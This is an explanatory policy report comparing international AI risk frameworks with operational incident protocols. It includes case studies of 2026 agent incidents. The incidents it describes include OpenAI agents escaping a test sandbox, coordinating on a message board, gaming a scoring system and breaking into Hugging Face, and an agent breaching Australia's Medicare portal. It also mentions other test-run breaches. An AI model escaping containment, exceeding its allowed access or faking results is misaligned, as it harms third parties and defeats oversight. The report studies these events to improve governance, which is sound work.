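# From conceptual frameworks to operational protocols in international AI risk management

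## What separates a risk framework from an operational protocol?

International AI risk management consists of the principles, laws, standards and institutions that governments, companies and international organisations use to try to limit the harm advanced AI could do across borders. Most of it is recent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of the most capable models, in 2023. Since then, governments have added a treaty, a European law, two United Nations bodies and a network of testing institutes, and companies have made several sets of promises.

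Nearly all of these are risk frameworks, meaning texts that set principles, categories or processes for managing risk without fixing who does what in a given event. An operational protocol is narrower. It is an agreed procedure that specifies what triggers it, who must warn whom, by when and with what information, and what happens next. (Diplomats also use "protocol" for a treaty added to an earlier treaty, which may contain no procedure at all.) A country can sign every framework on the list and still have no one to call when an AI system run by one of its companies breaks into computers abroad.

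### Frontier AI, incidents and the institutes that test models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, drafters define it in different ways. Some describe capability without using numbers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, covers models at the frontier of capability and the agents built on them, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. (An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out a task of many steps with little human involvement.) Other drafters count the arithmetic operations used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points to California's Senate Bill 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.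 The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations can therefore carry the heaviest European duties without counting as a frontier model under California's law, which complicates any warning system that has to work in both places.

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes harm. The World Internet Conference's researchers list physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and loss of property as typical harms. Legal definitions of an incident differ from this one and from each other. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an AI agent obtains the passwords to a hospital network, but a technician cuts the connection before it does any damage.

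A control incident is a significant action by an AI agent that breaches the limits set on its task or oversight, and that neither an operator nor an adversary directed. Such events need their own term because the AI system itself took the significant step. They may cause harm or be near misses. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests, and that the institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

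The UK body is an example of an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Official names vary and keep changing. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the international network that links the institutes has dropped the word "safety" from its title. The institutes matter here because they often have the only government staff who can read a technical account of a control incident and judge how bad it is. But their powers are mostly limited to making such judgments. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which include the EU and host no frontier developer, almost every evaluation body started without power to act on what it finds.

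### One principle and one rule

The gap between the two kinds of text is easiest to see with a sentence of each side by side.

Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The principle is sensible, and few governments would disagree with it.

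Outside AI, the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations on the spread of disease bind nearly every country. Under Article 6, a state that has assessed an event on its territory as a possible international health emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, through one designated national office and by the fastest means it has. An annex gives officials four questions about the event, such as whether it is serious and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to two of them is "yes", the state must notify the WHO. The national office must be reachable at all times.

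Suppose a government duty officer takes a call at 3 a.m. from an AI company. One of its agents left its test environment several hours ago and seems to have been inside a server in another country ever since. The officer can work out from the OECD principle that the company should have been able to switch the agent off. But the officer can't tell from it whether the event is serious enough to report, which office abroad to contact, whether the warning can wait until the minister is up, or whether they could lose their job for passing a company's confidential information to a foreign government.

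Under a rule like the one for epidemics, people have already answered those questions with lawyers present. The officer checks the event against a short list, finds that it qualifies, and calls a staffed number. The officer has this duty even if the minister is asleep. The rule gives a junior official the information needed to act and protects them from blame for acting. Without that protection, an official at 3 a.m. would naturally write a careful note and wait for morning.

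The rule also has weaknesses. Its 24-hour limit starts from the assessment rather than the event, so a government that doesn't want to report can prolong the assessment. A list of questions can also miss events that its drafters did not foresee. When an event fits none of the questions, the officer has to consider the purpose of the whole arrangement, which a statement of principle can explain.

### A test in six parts

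The comparison below uses six criteria written for this purpose. No treaty body or standards organisation has issued them, and others might reasonably divide them differently.

1. A trigger, meaning the condition that obliges someone to report or act, together with a threshold, the level of harm, scale or capability at which the trigger applies. A good one leads two officials with the same facts to the same answer most of the time.
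2. A sender with a deadline. "Stakeholders should share information" names a crowd, and crowds are slow.
3. A named recipient. Between governments this means a contact point: the named office that sends and receives warnings for a government at any hour.
4. Required content, so that the first message holds enough for the other side to do something before anybody knows the full story.
5. Authority for agreed actions. Someone must have the power, settled in advance, to cut off access, warn the operators of exposed systems or begin escalation, which means passing the incident to a higher level of authority and here usually means from national to international handling.
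6. Rehearsal with review. The usual rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Review means that people go back over exercises and real events and change the procedure where it failed.

Verification is a candidate for a seventh part. It means checking, by technical or other means, that what a state or company says about its AI is true. It is not on the list because a warning can be useful before anyone has checked it. Verification matters much more once governments start asking each other to stop doing something.

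In the table, "yes" means that a text specifies the item for incidents. "Partly" means that it specifies only some of the item, or does so only within one company or organisation.

### Nine instruments against the test

It helps to know first what each instrument is and where it stood in late 2026.

The OECD AI Principles date from 2019, and ministers revised them in 2024. By May of that year they had 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024). They take the form of a Recommendation, which carries a political commitment but no legal obligation. Ministers chose this form over the OECD's binding one, the Decision, which sets out specific rights and obligations for members and can include monitoring.

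In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with a wider membership, opened for signature the first AI treaty meant to bind its parties. The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, on 15 May 2026.

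A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, and has met once, in Geneva. Neither can bind a state. The institutes' network, founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is not based on a treaty either. Its members compare methods and jointly test models, and in February 2026 the network published points of consensus on automated evaluation.

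Several other texts address organisations that build or use AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, of October 2023, offers "voluntary guidance". The code is still active, and since February 2025 companies have been able to report publicly on how they apply it through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of that questionnaire in June and invited companies to update their answers every year. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by sixteen companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are also voluntary. The signatories promised to define thresholds of unacceptable risk and to publish frameworks for staying below them. Companies have continued to publish such frameworks, and Chinese firms have signed a similar commitment through an industry alliance.

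NIST, the American standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation, and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. In December 2023, the two main international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for AI. An auditor can certify a company against this standard, but no company has to adopt it unless a law or a customer requires it.

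Then there is the EU. Its AI Act is binding law, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those developers, and Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover. A General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025 spells out how a developer can meet the duties. Signing it is optional, and Meta declined. (A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, and news reports can make the two hard to tell apart.)

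| Instrument | Date and legal force | Trigger | Sender and deadline | Recipient | Content | Agreed actions | Rehearsal and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024; not binding | No | No | No | No | Partly: override or shutdown, by no one in particular | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code | 2023; voluntary | No | Partly: developers, no deadline | No | No | No | No |
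| Seoul commitments | 2024; voluntary | Partly: each company's own thresholds | Partly: companies, no deadline | Partly: home governments, as appropriate | No | Partly: the company holds back its model | No |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024; binding once in force | No | Partly: parties, no deadline | Partly: other parties, no named office | No | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 2025; not binding | No | No | No | No | No | No |
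| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024; no treaty | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2023; voluntary | No | Partly: the organisation, no deadline | Partly: those affected | No | Partly: deactivation, in-house | Partly: in-house review |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023; voluntary, certifiable | No | Partly: by the organisation's own plan | Partly: users | No | No | Partly: internal audit |
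| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | 2024 law; 2025 voluntary code | Yes: "serious incident" | Yes | Yes: the AI Office | Yes | Yes, in the EU market | Partly: review, no exercises |

A row of "no" in the table isn't necessarily a criticism. The UN panel exists to weigh evidence, much as the climate panel does, and it would be odd to fault a scientific committee for lacking round-the-clock staff. NIST wrote its framework for organisations that want to run their own affairs better. But the table shows that a government that needed a procedure tomorrow would find none outside the EU.

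The G7 code covers incident reporting but sets no deadline and doesn't require companies to notify any particular body. According to the text reproduced in TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, the second action is for developers to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities and, "where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse, after deployment". Another is for them to work towards sharing incident reports with industry, governments, civil society and academia. A company could comply with both in good faith by telling a university about an incident eight months later. The questionnaire that now accompanies the code doesn't close this gap, because it collects yearly accounts of a company's practices rather than reports of incidents as they happen.

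The Seoul commitments have a different problem. They include something like a trigger and an agreed action, since each company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the model's risk below a threshold. But the company sets the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and takes the action itself. Governments are involved only through a promise to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including home governments, as appropriate. This doesn't help the ministry in the country where the hacked server is located.

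The standards come from quality management, and their content reflects that. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five AI companies' safety frameworks with the general standards on risk management, ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. They found the standards stronger on nearly everything that keeps a system orderly, such as defining risk and justifying thresholds. However, the standards do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, while some of the companies' frameworks do. ISO/IEC 42001, which Ziosi and colleagues excluded as a management standard, goes a little further. It requires organisations that adopt it to document a plan for telling users about incidents, but lets them decide what the plan contains.

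The EU comes by far the closest to an operational protocol. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadline in days, depending on the harm, and lists what each report must contain. The AI Office can ask for a model to be restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU and California regimes by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither requires near misses to be reported or has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. The EU regime is a working template for a domestic protocol, but neither the Act nor the Code obliges the AI Office to warn a government outside the EU.

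### Binding law, detailed procedure and working practice

The table suggests at least three separate questions about an AI agreement: whether the text binds anyone, whether it contains a procedure, and whether anybody carries the procedure out. An instrument can do well on one of these and badly on the others. People often place agreements on a single scale from soft to hard, with a binding treaty at the far end, which can hide these differences.

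The Council of Europe's convention is the clearest case of law without procedure. Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 26 requires each party to have an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee this work. These duties concern what a state does at home and over years. If the convention were already in force when the duty officer's telephone rang, the relevant provision would be Article 25, under which the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information". "Shall" makes this a legal duty, but "as appropriate" gives the officer no more of a procedure to follow than the OECD principle did.

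Some of the drafting is better than that suggests. The convention mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, which would seem to exclude an agent that escapes during a laboratory test. But the drafters evidently foresaw this problem, because they kept the duty to exchange information out of that exemption and explicitly mentioned risks that have arisen "in research contexts". The convention does not cover national defence at all, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, a description that could be stretched to cover many frontier AI incidents.

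The convention's only reporting deadline gives each party two years from joining to tell the other parties what it has done to apply the treaty. That period hasn't started for any party because the treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the four missing ratifications had all arrived in mid-October 2026, the treaty would have come into force on 1 February 2027, with the first reports due by February 2029.

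The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law". As Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, explains it, the convention is hard in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing and don't yet have to change much at home. The signature has some legal weight, since under the general law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify. That restrains a government a little, but it doesn't give anyone a point of contact.

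Framework conventions are meant to establish general duties first and leave the detail to later instruments, and the preamble of this one expressly allows for that. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer contained few specific obligations, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. The lack of a procedure here may therefore be temporary, though a framework convention can also remain without one permanently.

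Unlike the treaty, the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign it may show by other means that it complies with the Act. Yet the Code sets deadlines and specifies the contents of a report, which the treaty does not. The companies' own safety frameworks are a weaker example of a detailed voluntary text. Ziosi and colleagues found capability thresholds and evaluation triggers in them and, in some, channels for reporting incidents. Microsoft's framework uses its reporting channels for serious incidents, and Anthropic's security standard refers to separate procedures for them. A voluntary text can be this detailed partly because the company that writes it can also rewrite it. For the same reason, other governments can't rely much on a procedure that one firm may drop.

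Schwab and colleagues measured how often law and detail go together. They read the legal and policy texts of their twenty jurisdictions provision by provision, looking at four areas that ranged from assessing risk before release to reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were concentrated in guidance and strategy papers, where, in the paper's words, "precision carries the least consequence". An exact definition in a strategy paper triggers no duty, and when a binding duty does not define what it covers, lawyers can argue for months about whether it has been triggered.

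The same paper helps explain why a legal duty to report may not reach frontier AI. Existing duties mostly use channels that legislators built for other purposes, and they apply to firms that those older regimes already supervised, usually companies that use AI. The developer of the model, who would know first about a control incident, often has no duty to tell anyone. The developer is also likely to be abroad, since these countries have no frontier developer of their own. The figures come from a working paper whose dataset is still being revised, so the exact percentages may shift, but only a large correction would change the overall findings.

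Practice is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. The best recent attempt is the World Internet Conference report, for which researchers rated 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to the end of August 2026. Sixteen countries had what the researchers call relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and fourteen had them for taking part in international mechanisms. Far fewer had them for the work that would matter in an emergency: six for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

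Those counts could be wrong in either direction. A rating based on public documents can miss a confidential line between two security agencies, and the report leaves out military AI, where such lines are perhaps most likely to exist. It can also credit a country with a reporting mechanism that looks stable on paper but has never carried a real warning. The grades are also the judgment of one group of researchers, and they don't show which seven countries would answer a call from one of the others. Still, the pattern fits what the instruments contain. The texts backed by the most governments contain the least procedure, so a country could take part in all of them without setting up a contact point.

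## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about cross-border response?

Australia belongs to the OECD, signed the Bletchley Declaration, and has its own AI safety institute. In September 2026 OpenAI, an American company, had to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website in June. It emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day.

This was one of two control incidents in 2026 with enough public information to reconstruct who knew what and when. In the other, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a US firm whose site developers use to store and share AI models and code. OpenAI warned Hugging Face much sooner after learning of its agents' role, but not because of any cross-border procedure.

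### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has an online portal where researchers look up statistics on the scheme's use. In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, meant only for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to the company's statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model should have answered from published statistics. Instead it found a way into the non-public part of the portal, ran commands there and copied internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

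Most of the dates below come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. Guardian Australia reported the 1 September meeting, and Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relayed that report. Dates follow Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June here but on 18 June in accounts that use American time.

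| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently no one |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old training and test runs | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles; neither raises the breach | OpenAI |
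| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI; the email sits unread |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Cybersecurity staff find the email in their daily sweep of the inbox | One team at Services Australia |
| 14–15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a security flaw; the agency's security chief alerts other technology executives | Services Australia's technical leadership |
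| About 19 September | Word reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York | The public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and the delay had three causes. For the first 54 days, OpenAI didn't know about the breach. It found it only because the Hugging Face affair had led it to search its past runs. Better monitoring could have shortened this period, but a reporting rule could not. OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 days before notifying the Australian government, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister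 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The last nine days, nearly a quarter of the delay after OpenAI's discovery, passed inside the government. OpenAI contributed to that part only by choosing the address it sent the notice to.

The email didn't help either, because it described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified and used, and it went to an inbox for reporting flaws in the agency's systems. The staff handled it as a flaw report and first checked that the flaw was real.

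The email also seems to have been wrong in saying that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. OpenAI's public statement later in September said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. The company may have learned more in between. But if four weeks of checking still left an error in a five-paragraph email, Australia gained little from the wait, and an early warning with corrections to follow would have served it better. Kwon came to the same view, telling the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

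Australia's first account also needed correcting. Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and confined to public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later, OpenAI said in a statement that agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of the Victorian health department. It said it was unclear how much of the system's material should have been open to them.

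Hardly any of the six parts of an operational protocol were in place. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure was up to the companies, so no trigger obliged OpenAI to report, and there was no deadline or required content. There was also no proper contact point. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that nobody was reading at 2:42 in the morning, rather than to Services Australia's security operations centre, which works around the clock. The agency had the authority to secure its own server and began to do so within days. Review came only afterwards, and there is no public sign that anyone had rehearsed such a case.

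Once the news reached Canberra, the prime minister's department ran a rapid review with the cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

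The first warning came from an American company, not a government, and went directly to one Australian agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported Albanese's statement that there had been no notification "at all" before 10 September. That makes an earlier tip from Washington or from another country's AI safety institute very unlikely. Albanese then complained directly to Altman. It isn't clear from these accounts whether any American agency knew about the breach before Australia did.

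On 10 November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* instead says the government is making it mandatory for companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. Legislation is due in 2027. The government released the recommendations without the findings behind them, so outsiders can't see what the review concluded about the nine days.

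### Hugging Face

The second case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of them. The agents working on those 198 began to look for help outside the sandbox. They left messages for one another on an internal software service and eventually used a flaw in that service to reach the internet.

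The two main accounts of what followed were both published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary of that work, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that they spent days working on ways to trick the test's scoring system into accepting answers they had cheated to get.

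| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees some of it around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Some OpenAI responders |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the internal service, shut it down and report a flaw to its developer, JFrog | OpenAI's responders; JFrog knows of the flaw |
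| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, though not whose agents did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI points to unexpected behaviour by its models | OpenAI, which sees no link yet |
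| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and calls again; the two companies compare notes | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI called Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, to find out whether OpenAI had been attacked too. Three days later, it called again to have the stolen credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. That was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the intruders. Willison (2026) picks this out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

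By then, eight weeks had passed since someone at OpenAI first noticed agents using the message board and going online without permission. The technical report acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand in early July what the board meant, and that some early signals could have led to action sooner. So the first failure was within one company, between staff who had seen something strange and managers who could have stopped the tests. A rule on notifying foreign governments would not have produced a warning, because nobody with the authority to send one understood that there was anything to warn about.

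OpenAI moved quickly after 20 July, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, whereas Services Australia wasn't told for 29 days. This may be partly because Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in and announced it publicly. Its investigators could match OpenAI's evidence with their own, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. Services Australia didn't know about its incident, so nobody there was asking questions. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that companies volunteer warnings sooner when the victim already knows about the incident.

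More of the six parts were present this time, all supplied by the companies. OpenAI's monitoring was a kind of trigger, though on 27 June it depended on the judgment of whoever was on call. There was no set deadline. OpenAI knew whom to contact, and its message included enough technical detail for Hugging Face to recognise the attack. Each company could act on its own systems. Hugging Face replaced its credentials, and OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July. The review was unusually thorough for this industry.

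The public record contains little about government involvement. OpenAI's account of its initial response names Hugging Face, JFrog, the security firm CrowdStrike and a cloud company whose customer the agents had also broken into. It names no government body, American or foreign, and mentions no international procedure. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so there was less need for one, although Hugging Face has users all over the world. Either company may have contacted a government agency without disclosing it.

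Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period ends three days before Hugging Face's announcement. The investigators therefore checked how the agents behaved, but the account of who told whom rests largely on statements from the companies involved.

### The British test runs and the other companies

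The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar trouble in its own tests. The nineteen unsanctioned actions it reported in July came from 10 of 122 evaluation runs, or about 8 percent. The institute ran these tests with internet access on and the model providers' safeguards off. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving the institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

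The British figure of 8 percent is a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because customers get models with the safeguards on, and those appear to matter a great deal. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack, a model's tendency to break into systems it had been told nothing about fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the British figure would be a poor guide even if the effect were much smaller. Capability tests also push models harder than most customers do, and OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to misbehave on difficult tasks and when they had longer to work.

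The figure is a better guide to the risks of testing. Developers and institutes will keep switching safeguards off for tests, because they can't otherwise measure what a model can do. If a model reaches a computer abroad during one of these tests, a government institute rather than a company may have to send the warning.

Other developers have also had breaches. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reported that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test in May. That breach was public by late September at the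 latest. Meta has also disclosed a breach during a test.

There were certainly more incidents than these. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, so cross-border warnings had become regular work for at least one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Only some of those cases would have required contacting another country.

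### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some computer security practitioners see little in these incidents that calls for new international mechanisms. In their view, OpenAI built a leaky sandbox, gave its models impossible tasks and ignored its own alarms. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. The Australian portal was a legacy system. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and Marles described its impact as relatively minor. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. On this view, the remedy would be better engineering and the incident response that companies and governments already have.

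The Hugging Face case supports this view. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, replaced the stolen credentials and told the public three days after the attack ended, all before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. These are the steps a competent company takes after any break-in. The flaw in JFrog's software was reported to JFrog through the usual channel. The Australian response was slow, but it too sped up without a treaty. Kwon told the hearing that new monitoring had let OpenAI warn New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, according to Ubirata Online's *OpenAI admite que resposta a invasão de sites do governo Australian*.

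But the engineering explanation does not easily account for what happened in the first week of July. OpenAI found the compromised service, took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route. The configuration fix lasted about a day because the models still tended to look for a way out. OpenAI traces that tendency to training, where such behaviour had sometimes earned a reward and became more common over time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that this was a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. One of METR's investigators went further in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

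Speed is also a problem. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running their first code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several parts of the company's systems. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost three times as long. The delay did no harm in September because the break-in was by then nearly three months old.

A larger difficulty is that ordinary cyber response usually starts when a victim notices something. Services Australia hadn't, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have done so without OpenAI's email. Criminals who break into a server don't tell its owner, but an AI developer can, and in this case OpenAI was the only party that knew. Data breach laws tend to put the duty to notify on the organisation whose data was taken, which doesn't help when that organisation is unaware of the breach and the developer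 is in another country.

A government could close that gap by adding a reporting duty for developers to its existing cyber law, and the two cases give no strong reason to create a separate system for AI. The cases are also limited as evidence because both break-ins had ended before OpenAI sent its warnings, the Australian one months earlier and the one at Hugging Face a week earlier. No government has yet had to respond to a foreign company's agent while it was still inside the country's systems.

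## Why have international AI risk frameworks stayed conceptual?

In September 2026, Services Australia already had a security operations centre that worked around the clock. The only missing step was to tell AI companies to call it, and none of the international texts Australia had joined included that step. Some researchers and policy analysts attribute gaps like this one to unsettled science. Others say that whoever prepares for an AI emergency bears the costs while everybody else gets most of the benefit, or that governments that disagree can only sign vague statements. The drafters may also have focused on preventing accidents and given little thought to what happens afterwards.

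All four explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Funding research and waiting makes sense if the science is the obstacle, but ten more years of research may change very little if the problem is who pays.

### Unsettled science

A reporting rule needs a threshold based on a measurement that different governments trust, and few such measurements exist for frontier AI. On this view, diplomats write in general terms because anything more exact would be arbitrary, or out of date by the time ministers signed it. The training-compute thresholds in European and Californian law, 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively, illustrate the problem, since no experiment shows that serious risk begins at either level.

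The best material for this view is in an Oxford-led survey, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). It reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the questions that remain open into three classes.

Researchers have not reached scientific or technical consensus on one class of questions, which includes how to test a model's capabilities in a valid and reproducible way. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the score, and testers may give a model less computing time or worse tools than its later users will. Two government institutes could therefore test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

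Another class covers conflicts with established risk management. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Both set limits on how likely a harm may be. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. But a regulator can't judge how likely a damaging break-in is just from a model's ability to help someone break into a computer, because the likelihood also depends on who has access to the model and how good the defences are.

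The last class is poor implementation despite consensus, and Ziosi and colleagues place serious incident reporting in it. Incident databases use incompatible fields, reporting outside the EU is largely voluntary, and only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible correction.

The survey labels 19 of its 39 problems as conflicts with established practice, 12 as failures of implementation and 8 as cases of missing consensus. These counts don't measure how much of the difficulty is scientific, because the survey describes its list as illustrative and warns that an area with few listed problems may be too poorly understood for anyone to ask clear questions about it. Some labels are also debatable. Incident reporting is labelled a problem "despite consensus", which is hard to reconcile with the survey's remark that no shared definition of a reportable incident exists. The survey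 also covers how organisations manage risk and doesn't set out to explain why diplomats write as they do.

The dispute over capability thresholds is still good evidence for the scientific explanation. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others use successive thresholds to require stronger safeguards. Governments that wanted a common threshold would have to choose between these approaches with little data on which works. But the dispute is also partly about who has the authority to set thresholds. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the airlines or manufacturers.

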